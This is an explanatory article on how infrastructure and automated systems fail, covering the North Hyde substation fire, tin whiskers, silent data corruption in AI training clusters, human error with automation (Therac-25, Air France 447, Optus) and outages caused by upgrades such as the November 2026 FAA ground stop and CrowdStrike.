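On the night of 20 March 2025 a transformer caught fire at the North Hyde substation in west London. The fire cut power to 71,655 homes and businesses, and Heathrow Airport closed for most of the following day. The *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) by NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, traced the fire to a high-voltage bushing, the insulated connector through which current enters the transformer. Water had most likely got into the bushing and caused a short circuit, and the resulting arc ignited the oil, but the fire destroyed too much evidence for investigators to be certain.

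National Grid, which owned the transformer, had known about the moisture for almost seven years. In July 2018 engineers took oil samples from the bushings, and one fell into the most serious category in the company's guidance. This meant "an imminent fault", and the transformer was to stay out of service until someone replaced the bushing or took other precautions. Staff entered the reading in the online system, but the transformer went back into service. In 2020 the company issued a clearer procedure for oil sampling but did not require anyone to review old results.

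The transformer's next basic maintenance was due by March 2023. A change of policy that year lengthened the interval from four years to five and so moved the deadline to March 2024. National Grid planned the work four times:

| Planned date | Why it did not happen |
|---|---|
| 4 October 2021 | National Grid gave priority to riskier work elsewhere |
| 10 October 2022 | A problem arose on a neighbouring transformer |
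| 2 September 2024 | A defect at another substation meant the grid needed North Hyde |
| 19 May 2025 | National Grid postponed it to November to make better use of its resources |

Each reason is sensible on its own, and the people who weighed the risks did not have the 2018 reading. Basic maintenance did not include sampling the bushing oil, so doing the maintenance on time might not have saved the transformer. NESO treats the overdue maintenance as a missed opportunity to sample the oil, because engineers can take samples only when a transformer is switched off. In the meantime, National Grid sent inspectors every three months with infrared cameras and radio receivers. They reported no concerns in December 2024, and their next visit was due three days after the fire. The transformer's official end-of-life score was 12.7 out of 100, where 100 means worn out, but the score left out the bushings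 because they are replaceable.

A spare transformer took over at once, and for 28 minutes no customer lost power. Then heat from the fire damaged the transformer next to the burning one. Both dated from 1968, before National Grid's standards called for wide spacing or fire walls. The protection system disconnected the damaged transformer and also the spare, which by then shared its circuit. Heathrow had two other supply points, but it did not normally connect them to each other, and its plan allowed 10 to 12 hours for switching the load across by hand. New Energy World's *Heathrow substation fire caused by moisture in electrics* (2025) reported that the airport's closure disrupted more than 270,000 passenger journeys. Ofgem, the energy regulator, opened its *Investigation into National Grid Electricity Transmission plc* to establish whether the company had breached its legal duties.

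### How decay misleads automation

Decay can also cause failures that are hard to notice, because the machine keeps running while its controller receives false information. If a temperature sensor drifts until it reads five degrees low, the controller adds heat until the reading matches the target. The process then runs five degrees too hot while the display shows the target temperature. The better the controller is at holding its target, the less likely an operator is to notice the fault from the display.

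Corroded contacts cause a related problem in industrial sensors, many of which signal their reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. The scale starts at 4 so that a broken wire, which carries no current, does not look like a low reading. A corroded terminal is harder to recognise because the resistance it adds may leave the power supply able to drive the current for ordinary readings but not the full 20 milliamps. The gauge then reads correctly in normal conditions but too low when the true value is dangerously high.

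Manufacturers plate many electronic parts with tin to prevent corrosion, but pure tin sometimes grows fine metal hairs, or whiskers, up to about 10 millimetres long. A whisker that touches a neighbouring conductor causes a short circuit, which can produce a false signal. In April 2005 a whisker on a circuit card at the Millstone 3 nuclear plant in Connecticut caused the protection system to falsely register low steam pressure. The protection system then started one of two emergency injection systems and shut down the reactor from full power. NRC's *Issue 200* lists several such events since 1987. The regulator judged none of them significant for safety and dropped the matter, which is reasonable for a fault that mostly causes unnecessary shutdowns.

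Satellites cannot be taken out of service for repair. NASA's *Whisker Failures* lists eight commercial satellites, each with a main and a backup control processor, that reportedly lost one or both to tin whiskers. Four lost both, although Galaxy IV's first failure had another cause. On the other three, the backup failed between 16 months and almost five years after the main processor. The backups had the same tin-plated relays, which had been growing whiskers for just as long.

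Whiskers are also difficult to test for. In a piece of power-industry equipment described in NASA's *Anecdote #1*, a whisker took about 20 years to bridge a gap of a millimetre or less, and engineers have no accepted way to speed up the growth in a laboratory. A loose whisker may move before anyone finds it. According to Evertiq's *Examples of tin-whiskers failures*, radar faults in US F-15 fighters came and went as vibration moved the whiskers. Adding lead to the tin suppresses the growth, but manufacturers have largely abandoned lead because it is toxic. A purchasing rule may not help either. *A History of Tin Whiskers* (Leidecker, 2006) shows a wrecked relay that contained pure tin, although the buyer had ordered it to a military specification prohibiting pure tin inside.

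### Wear and hidden errors in AI hardware

The processors that run AI models also wear out. Heat and current gradually shift atoms in a chip's wiring and weaken the insulation in its transistors. Some chips also leave the factory with flaws that cause errors only on certain instructions or at certain temperatures. A failing chip usually crashes or reports an error, but sometimes it returns a wrong result without any warning, which is called silent data corruption.

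In 2021, engineers at Meta described a processor in which one core calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0, when the answer, rounded down, is 156. A program that used this calculation to work out file sizes treated some files as empty and skipped them, so data went missing from a database. Google engineers reported the same year that they found a few such cores in every several thousand machines.

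Training a large AI model is especially exposed to bad hardware, because thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) work on one calculation and combine their results at every step. If one of them stops, the rest have to wait. If one returns a wrong number, the error can spread to all the others. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives unusually full figures for a cluster of 16,384 GPUs:

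- Unexpected interruptions in 54 days: 419, or one about every 3.1 hours
- Share from confirmed or suspected hardware problems: about 78%
- Interruptions put down to silent data corruption: 6
- GPU-hours per interruption: 16,384 × 3.1 ≈ 51,000

The last figure means that a single GPU, with its share of the network and other equipment, would cause an interruption about once in six years, but a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would stop every half hour at the same rate. Meta's cluster still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, because software regularly saved the state of the model and restarted training from the last saved copy. Engineers had to make major interventions only three times.

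Restarting a system does not correct a wrong number that nobody has noticed. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes one remedy, which is to repeat any training step whose figures look suspicious and compare the results. The system repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed hardware corruption, or roughly one in every 6,700 steps overall. The true rate may be higher, because an error too small to look suspicious would not have triggered a repeat.

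### What corrosion costs

NACE International, an association of corrosion engineers, estimated in 2016 that corrosion cost the world $2.5 trillion a year, or 3.4% of global output in 2013. Because nobody can add up the actual bills, NACE used existing studies of individual countries to work out the cost of corrosion as a share of output in farming, industry and services, then applied those shares to the rest of the world. The total covers spending such as coatings, resistant alloys, repairs and early replacement, and mostly leaves out injuries and environmental damage. It is best read as a rough magnitude, because it depends heavily on a few national studies, some of them decades old, and on the assumption that factories corrode in much the same way in countries that weren't studied. NACE also thought that known methods could save between 15% and 35% of the cost, although its members sell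 many of those methods.

The US military estimated that corrosion cost it about $20 billion a year in the 2010s. Its analysts worked down from the total maintenance budget, separately added up individual repair records that involved corrosion, then reconciled the two results. This estimate is more reliable than the global one because it uses real work orders, but it still depends on what technicians write down. If a mechanic records "replaced bracket" without mentioning the rust, the repair is not counted unless an analyst infers the cause.

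### What inspection and remote monitoring can detect

Visual inspection is cheap and finds rust, leaks and flaking paint. It cannot show how deep a crack is, and at North Hyde the water in the bushing was invisible from outside. Ultrasonic gauges measure the thickness of metal at a single point by sending a pulse of sound into it and timing the echo from the far side. An inspector who takes 100 readings, each covering one square centimetre, on a tank with 100 square metres of wall has measured a ten-thousandth of it. Those readings are enough to track uniform corrosion but will very likely miss a pit. Cracks are even harder to measure, and in 2022 EDF had to develop a new ultrasonic method to find the depth of those in its pipes.

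Inspections also have to be frequent enough to catch damage in time. Davis-Besse refuelled about every two years, and boric acid at its fastest could have corroded through the reactor head in less time. Continuous monitoring avoids the wait between inspections, but only for what it measures. Some British transformers already have equipment that continuously checks for the small internal sparks that come before a breakdown, and NESO thought it might have caught the fault at North Hyde. National Grid had decided that the site did not meet its criteria for installing it. The company's quarterly surveys there could detect heat or sparks once damage had begun, but not the moisture that led to them. Remote sensors also drift and corrode, so someone has to check them periodically against a trusted instrument.

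Detecting a fault is of little use if nobody acts on it. After the fire, DNV (2025), an engineering consultancy, audited 20 National Grid substations and found the company's maintenance broadly in line with good practice. However, engineers had taken only 72.8% of bushing oil samples on time, against 93.8% of main tank samples, which can be taken without switching the transformer off. At some sites DNV saw corrosion for which nobody had raised a work order. Repairs prompted by an inspection had no required completion date, so DNV could not tell whether they were late. Ofgem's *Independent Asset Audit on critical National Grid Electricity Transmission (NGET) substation assets* (2026) asked for better sampling, closer tracking of postponed work and target dates for such repairs. National Grid (2026) replied that it had already clarified its guidance on bushings and that a new asset management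 system, due that year, would track the dates.

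## How people make errors when machines do most of the work

The transformer at North Hyde went back into service although someone had already entered the alarming moisture reading in a computer. Staff may have overlooked the reading, misjudged what it meant or skipped a check to save time. Psychologists treat these as different kinds of error because they need different remedies.

A slip happens when someone has the right plan but does the wrong thing, such as typing X instead of E. A mistake happens when someone carries out the wrong plan as intended, as when a technician follows the procedure for a different machine. A deliberate shortcut, which psychologists call a violation, happens when someone knowingly breaks a rule, usually to save time and usually without harm. Telling people to be careful does little to prevent slips, because they are unintended, but a better layout of controls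 may help. Training can prevent some mistakes. Shortcuts tend to persist until managers change the rule or the workload that makes it hard to follow. These categories can overlap, because a shortcut that everybody takes soon becomes the normal way of working.

Automation removes many opportunities for slips because people press fewer buttons. It also changes the work that remains, and "Ironies of Automation" (1983) is still the classic account of how.

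### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, drew her examples from process plants and aircraft cockpits. Her central argument has four steps:

1. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate.
2. What remains is mostly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.
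3. Skills fade without use. A practised operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After years of watching, the practised operator may control the plant like a beginner.
4. An operator usually has to take over because something is wrong, so the job then demands more skill than usual.

Automation can also weaken operators' knowledge, because people retrieve facts easily if they use them often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. In manual plants, they sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't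 have time to do that.

Monitoring an automated system is also harder than it looks. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without paying attention to them. And if a computer makes decisions faster and from more information than a person can, the person cannot check them as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

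Bainbridge reasoned mostly from other people's studies, and later tests support some of her claims better than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away the automation. The pilots' hand-flying had held up reasonably well despite little practice, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position, working out the next step and recognising failed instruments.

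Recent studies suggest that relying on AI can also leave people less skilled. A study published in 2025 covered doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. In a randomised trial that Anthropic published in January 2026, 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, against 67% for those without, and the gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. This result is close to Bainbridge's worry about the next generation, although the trial measured learning over only one session.

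### Overtrust, mode confusion and too many alarms

People who rely on a machine that is usually right tend to stop checking it. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures, so the misses came from divided attention. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 1999 that students with an automated aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without one noticed 97% of the same events.

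The effect also appears in people who know AI makes mistakes. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. Those who received sound advice scored 84.9%, while those who received deliberately wrong advice on half of the cases scored 73.3%.

People supervising AI agents (AI models that act through tools over many steps) also give them more freedom as they gain experience, though not always carelessly. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to watch the agent and intervene when needed instead of approving each step. This works only if they notice the steps that matter.

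Operators can also make errors through mode confusion, when they give a command thinking the machine is in one mode, but it is in another where the command has a different effect. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The most likely explanation is that the crew entered "33" to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, while the autopilot was in a mode where 33 meant 3,300 feet a minute, about four times as steep. Confusion over which station controlled the steering also contributed to the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*. Practice does not eliminate the problem. When Nadine Sarter and colleagues tracked the eyes of 20 airline pilots in a simulator, the pilots often failed to check the mode they had selected or to notice when it changed automatically.

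Alarms meant to catch what people miss can arrive faster than anyone can read them. Before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in under 11 minutes. Over time, false alarms also lead people to ignore warnings. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. When only a quarter of the alarms were true, they ignored roughly three-quarters of them.

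### Therac-25: an error message that operators had learned to ignore

The Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the cases from lawsuits and regulators' files. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off if the equipment was in the wrong position. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. The company's safety analysis excluded programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without giving a reason.

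The machine stopped often and displayed messages such as "Malfunction" followed by a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. After a minor stop, the operator could press P to proceed, up to five times. One clinic reported around 40 dose-rate faults on some days. An operator testified that her instructors had told her about so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

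On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed X for X-ray when she meant E for electron. She corrected the mistake and pressed return quickly to move through the remaining entries. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made in that time. This fault was a race condition, like the one at AWS. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one she had requested, so she pressed P to proceed. She could not see or hear the patient, who was already trying to get off the table, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He had been prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000, and he died five months after the accident.

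AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault and said an overdose was impossible. The clinic resumed treatments on 7 April, and four days later the same operator made and corrected the same slip with another patient, who died within three weeks. The operator remembered exactly what she had done, and with her help the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, found that the fault appeared only when someone edited the entries quickly. A slower, less experienced typist would probably not have triggered it.

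### Air France 447: a sudden handover

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and 4 minutes and 23 seconds later the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

The captain was resting, and two co-pilots had the controls. The aircraft's computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but they displayed no message about this to the crew. Instead, the screen listed the consequences one after another, such as the loss of automatic thrust. The pilot flying pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it.

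Then the warning became misleading. The software rejected readings of the wing's angle whenever the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, which silenced the warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose back up.

This is close to the emergency that Bainbridge described. The automation handed control to the pilots without warning, they had bad information, and neither had practised flying by hand at high altitude or handling unreliable speed readings there. But they had some chance to recover. The speed on the left-hand display was correct again after 29 seconds, and the other co-pilot saw that they were climbing and told his colleague several times to descend.

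### Optus, September 2025: ten mistakes in one upgrade

Just after midnight on 18 September 2025, the Australian telephone company Optus began a routine firewall upgrade. For almost 14 hours afterwards, most calls to the emergency number 000 failed on part of its network. Optus's chief executive blamed "human error", according to The New Daily's *Optus appoints review chair after triple-zero disaster* (2025). The company then asked Kerry Schott, a former head of Sydney Water, to conduct an independent review.

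Schott found at least ten mistakes by Optus and its contractor Nokia. According to the broadcaster RNZ's summary, Optus gave Nokia the wrong instructions, and Nokia chose and approved a method that shut down key equipment without redirecting calls. Ordinary calls still went through by another route, so the network seemed to be working even though emergency calls were failing. Ground News' *Australia's Optus September Outage Review Flags Urgent Protocol Gaps* reports that 75% of 605 calls failed, and that five people rang Optus's call centre about the problem but staff did not pass their warnings on. Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) links two deaths to the failed calls.

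Choosing the wrong method was a mistake in the psychologists' sense. Other errors look more like shortcuts. Vercoe reported in *Optus criticised for failures in fatal emergency call outage* that the company had ignored basic protocols. A phone that cannot make an emergency call on its own network should switch to another company's, but many phones failed to do so. This problem went beyond Optus, and the newsletter of the telecommunications society TelSoc called it the "sleeper issue" of the review.

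### Putting a number on human error

Nuclear regulators and some other industries want to know how likely an operator is to get a step wrong. Engineers usually start with a standard probability for a type of task and multiply it by factors for the conditions. In HEART, a British method from the 1980s, each factor has a maximum effect, and the analyst judges what proportion of it applies:

- Probability = basic rate × [(maximum effect − 1) × proportion + 1], with one bracket for each factor

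A technician restoring equipment to service from a written procedure has a basic error rate of 0.003. Time pressure can multiply this by up to 11 and inexperience by up to 3. Two analysts can both follow the method correctly and get different results. One who judges that 40% of the first effect and 50% of the second apply gets 0.003 × 5 × 2 = 0.03, or one error in 33 attempts. Another who chooses 80% and 100% gets 0.003 × 9 × 3 = 0.081, or one in 12.

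Having a second person check the work makes the error rate harder to estimate. If each person errs once in 100 times, independently of the other, both will be wrong once in 10,000 times. But the checker may trust the colleague or work from the same wrong instructions. Under the 1983 US nuclear handbook's formula for strong dependence, the checker misses about half of the first person's errors, so both are wrong about once in 200 times, which is 50 times as often as if they erred independently.

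The basic error rates come from limited data and expert judgement, and they fit routine steps much better than a crew's misunderstanding of an unfamiliar emergency. When researchers compared predictions with the performance of real crews in nuclear control-room simulators, the predictions varied widely, even between teams of analysts using the same method. The methods are still useful for finding the weakest step in a procedure, because inaccurate estimates can still put the steps in the right order.

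### What outage surveys blame on people

Surveys of data centres produce very different figures for human error, mainly because their questions differ. In Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026), 92% of respondents said human error had contributed at least a little to their serious outages of the past three years. They split almost evenly between calling the contribution minor, moderate and major. BRG's *When Cyber Meets Concrete* cites a 2025 report in which nearly 40% of organisations had suffered a major outage caused by human error. Both figures can be right, because human error can contribute to an outage without causing it.

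Uptime does not count human error as a root cause. If a generator fails to start because someone maintained it badly, Uptime usually records the outage as a power failure. In its list of major outages in 2025, it gives "Cooling failure" as the cause of an 11-hour interruption to trading at the exchange operator CME, even though the interruption followed a procedural error during maintenance.

Among respondents who described how people had contributed, 59% said staff had not followed procedures, and 36% said the procedures were incorrect. Respondents could give both answers, and the survey does not show how often staff ignored a procedure because it was wrong or unworkable. The respondents are also not neutral, because they work for the organisations that wrote the procedures. In a separate Uptime survey, 87% of those with a recent serious outage thought better management, processes or configuration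 would have prevented it.

### Is "human error" a cause?

Many safety researchers regard "human error" as a label that people attach to bad design after an accident. The Therac machines offer an unusually clear test of this view because the Therac-20 contained the same software fault as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, new students learning on a Therac-20 made all sorts of odd corrections at the keyboard, and the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week. Its separate circuits kept the beam off, so nobody received an overdose. People made similar slips on both machines, and the hardware determined whether a patient died. This lesson has been only partly learned, since software often controls the hardware backups that machines still have, as Leveson noted in *The Therac-25* 30 years after the accidents.

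Air France 447 is harder to classify. One way to test for bad design is to ask whether other competent people would have done the same. Other crews who lost their speed readings at altitude had also failed to use the correct procedure and had tended to dismiss brief stall warnings as false. That suggests problems with training and design. But those crews kept control of their aircraft, and the long nose-up inputs on Flight 447 were not typical.

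French courts have also disagreed. A lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023, finding "no indisputable link of causality" between their errors and the crash (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). In May 2026 an appeal court convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible" (Arab News, *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter over 2009*, 2026). The companies had blamed the pilots. The court accepted that the pilots might have made errors but held that nobody had prepared them for an "extremely complex failure" (Dawn, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash*). Accident investigators had described the failure as a "simple" loss of speed readings that the crew never recognised. Airbus has announced an appeal to France's highest court (Airbus,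 *AF447 Flight*, 2026).

People differ in skill and diligence, so design does not explain every error. In a 2013 study of 20 surgeons in Michigan, colleagues rated each surgeon's skill from a video of one operation. Patients of the lowest-rated quarter had complications in 14.5% of operations, compared with 5.2% for the highest-rated quarter. Leveson and Turner credit much of what is known about the Therac-25 to the persistence of Hager, a hospital physicist, although the manufacturer, AECL, had the same chance to find the fault.

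Accountability also matters because people have less reason to follow a protocol if nobody answers for ignoring it. Optus's chairman promised financial penalties and "termination in appropriate cases", according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. But people who fear punishment hide their errors. If the Tyler operator had kept quiet, Hager could hardly have reproduced the fault. Many airlines and hospitals therefore try to punish recklessness but not honest slips. The same standard should apply to managers and designers. After AECL had learned of the injury to a patient in Ontario, it told two hospitals that an overdose was impossible, which is much harder to excuse than an operator pressing P.

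### Training, displays and manual fallback

Training works best when it includes surprise. In 2013 Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots emergencies such as a stall. The pilots responded quickly and correctly when the emergency was presented as it had been in training, but slowly and inconsistently when it came unexpectedly. In a 2018 experiment with 20 pilots, Annemarie Landman and colleagues found that those who had practised on varied and unpredictable problems coped better with a new one. Both studies were small and took place in simulators, but they fit Bainbridge's advice to teach general strategies, since operators can't rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen. She also thought that operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they get the least practice.

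Changing a display can permanently remove a particular source of error. After the Strasbourg crash, Airbus changed the autopilot display to show descent rate with four digits, so that 3,300 feet a minute no longer resembled 3.3 degrees. Broader redesigns have had more mixed results. In a 2008 test in a nuclear control-room simulator, displays that showed how the plant's processes were connected helped operators understand events their procedures did not cover, but gave little advantage in familiar ones.

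Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift. Parasuraman and colleagues tested a version of this in 1996 and found that people who took back a task for ten minutes were better at catching the automation's failures afterwards. Such practice also keeps a manual fallback usable, though often at much lower capacity, as when NATS staff had to type in flight plans themselves. In December 2015, after hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, the utilities restored supply within about six hours by sending out crews who still knew how to close breakers by hand.

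## How upgrades and security patches cause outages

Optus was upgrading a firewall when its emergency calls failed. Cloudflare's outage came just after its engineers changed database permissions, and Britain's flight-planning software failed after losing a safety check in a rewrite. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, reports that roughly 70% of outages came from changes to a live system. That figure reflects only Google's experience, and Google changes its software far more often than a power station does, but engineers in most industries treat upgrades as risky.

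### Why working systems fail when people change them

Upgrades often connect new equipment to a legacy system, which is old equipment or software still in service that few people fully understand. A new device may send messages that modern equipment handles easily but the old equipment does not. Engineers can test for this only if their laboratory has the same old equipment, with the same settings and a similar load.

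Old code can also depend on things that nobody wrote down. In 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital installed new trading software that reused a marker from a function the company had abandoned in 2003 but left on its servers. A technician copied the new software to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. On 1 August orders carrying the marker reached that server and started the old function, which bought and sold without stopping. Knight lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

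Knight's servers were running a mix of old and new software, which is normal during an upgrade. A system with ten components, each in its old or new version, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. Testing only the complete old system and the complete new one covers two of them.

Success in the early stages can make people less careful. The Canadian telephone company Rogers planned an upgrade of its core network in seven steps and rated the first as high risk. Under its scoring method, the success of the earlier steps reduced the sixth to low risk. During that step, on 8 July 2022, staff removed a filter that had limited the routing information reaching the core routers. The extra information overwhelmed the routers, and more than 12 million customers lost service, many for about a day. None of the earlier steps had removed that filter, so their success was little evidence that the sixth was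 safe.

### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

On Friday 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, stopped nearly all departures because of a fault in its telecommunications network. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The network connects control centres with remote radars and radio stations. The contractor L3Harris owns and operates it and has been moving it from copper wires to optical fibre.

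The trouble began at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) gives the early steps as the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, described them to Congress. The FAA's own account of the afternoon appears in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

1. On 21 October an L3Harris technician tried to install a new router at El Dorado and failed.
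2. The technician came back on 13 November. The main fibre line had a fault that he did not know about, and it kept the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the change through.
3. This set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line. The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every 4 to 5 seconds, or 200 to 250 a second.
4. Radar feeds and aircraft communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and the instability spread to some of the facilities that handle planes near airports.
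5. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time the FAA halted departures. Some 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and all of them landed safely.
6. Investigators found excess traffic at two sites, El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. L3Harris blocked both and the network stabilised. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m.

Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, so controllers never lost all contact with aircraft. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, although the FAA does not attribute all of these to the ground stop. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026) puts the total at more than 18,000 over three days, with over 1.5 million passengers affected.

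A rate of 250 connection attempts a second is modest for modern equipment. According to Burke (2026), in *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation*, the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, said the new routers elsewhere in the network had kept working while old Cisco devices became flooded. The FAA was replacing devices that Cisco had made between 2001 and 2006. It blamed this legacy network and said its modernisation work was not at fault. That is hard to accept as it stands, because the old devices had carried air traffic data for some 20 years despite their latent fault, until a new router installed to replace old equipment triggered the outage.

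The flood seems to have come from a feature called broadcasting, in which a device sends the same message to many others at once. If the connections form a loop, copies can return to devices that have already handled them and go round again. A source Burke does not name said that nobody should have turned this feature on in a large legacy system. After the ground stop, the FAA disabled broadcasting on the routers where the flood began and on about 60 similar ones.

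### Competing explanations

Two and a half weeks later, the organisations involved still disagreed about the cause. L3Harris (2026) issued a statement on 30 November, Bedford testified to a House committee on 1 December, and Duffy testified to a Senate committee the next day. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns Juniper, the router's maker, had already defended its product.

| | What went wrong | Remedy under way or requested |
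|---|---|---|
| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and a recent switch from copper to fibre made the problem worse | New software from the router's maker |
| Bedford (FAA) | A "bad installation" on a faulty fibre line | Closer supervision of the contractor |
| Duffy (Transportation Department) | L3Harris configured the router wrongly and did not monitor the network adequately | Another company to monitor L3Harris, and stricter FAA oversight |
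| HPE | Nothing in the router, which worked as the installer had configured it | None for the router itself |

These explanations can all be true. A router may have a feature that old equipment cannot tolerate, an installer may leave it switched on, and a faulty line may then expose the problem. Each organisation has emphasised a part that someone else was responsible for, although Bedford and Duffy both admitted that the FAA should have supervised L3Harris more closely. Duffy also had a budget request to justify, because after the ground stop he asked Congress for $50 billion for air traffic control, having asked for $30 billion days earlier.

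Engineers could narrow the disagreement by connecting the same router, with the same settings, to the same old equipment over a sound fibre line. If the flood still occurred, the fault in the line would not be necessary to cause it, and the cause would lie in the router's settings or in how the two types of router interact. If the flood occurred only with the faulty line, Bedford's explanation would be stronger. L3Harris has both the router and one of the old Cisco devices in its Florida laboratory, where FAA staff joined the investigation.

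Evidence about what happened on the day is harder to get. Duffy told senators, "I can't get the logs because they own it", and the FAA had been unable to interview the technician. L3Harris disputes that it withheld the logs, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). After the hearing, Duffy's department asked its inspector general to investigate the company's testing before installation, the quality of the installation, and the company's monitoring and response. L3Harris welcomed the investigation. Until the inspector general reports, Bedford's "bad installation" is best treated as a preliminary root cause, as ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) called it.

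Poor monitoring matters whichever explanation is right, because it made the outage longer. L3Harris took several hours to find the source, according to CBS News' *During nationwide ground stop, L3Harris struggled to find location of system outage* (2026). Associated Press' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026) quotes Duffy's promise that "This particular incident will not happen again". He may be right, since the broadcasting feature is off, but similar outages have happened before, also while somebody was working on a live system. In 2009 a technician from Harris, a forerunner of L3Harris, misconfigured a router and caused an outage that delayed 820 flights, according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). In January 2023 contractors working on a database of safety notices to pilots accidentally deleted files, which stopped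 departures nationwide.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024: a file sent to everyone at once

CrowdStrike's Falcon security software monitors computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent a new configuration file to customers' Windows machines. Computers that received it crashed, and many crashed again every time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks.

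The file described a type of suspicious behaviour for Falcon to look for, using 21 pieces of information, but the Falcon software supplied only 20. Earlier files and the company's tests had accepted any value for the last piece, so the software never read it. The new file required a specific value, so Falcon looked for it beyond the end of its list, in memory it was not supposed to read, and crashed. Because Falcon runs inside the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed too. CrowdStrike's separate program for checking such files before release missed the problem because it was also built to expect 21 inputs.

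Many customers had guarded against a bad update by staying one or two versions behind the latest Falcon software, which CrowdStrike allowed, so that other customers would meet any problems first. They could not delay configuration files, which went to everyone at once so that Falcon could recognise new attacks quickly. The company treated these files as data and therefore as safer than code, but a bad file can crash a program just as bad code can. Cloudflare's oversized feature file caused the same kind of failure 16 months later.

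A staged rollout would have prevented most of the damage. Engineers release a change to a few machines first and widen the release only if those machines keep working. Nearly every computer that loaded the file crashed, so releasing it to a few dozen machines would have revealed the fault within minutes. Even a first stage as large as 1% of the affected machines would have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million.

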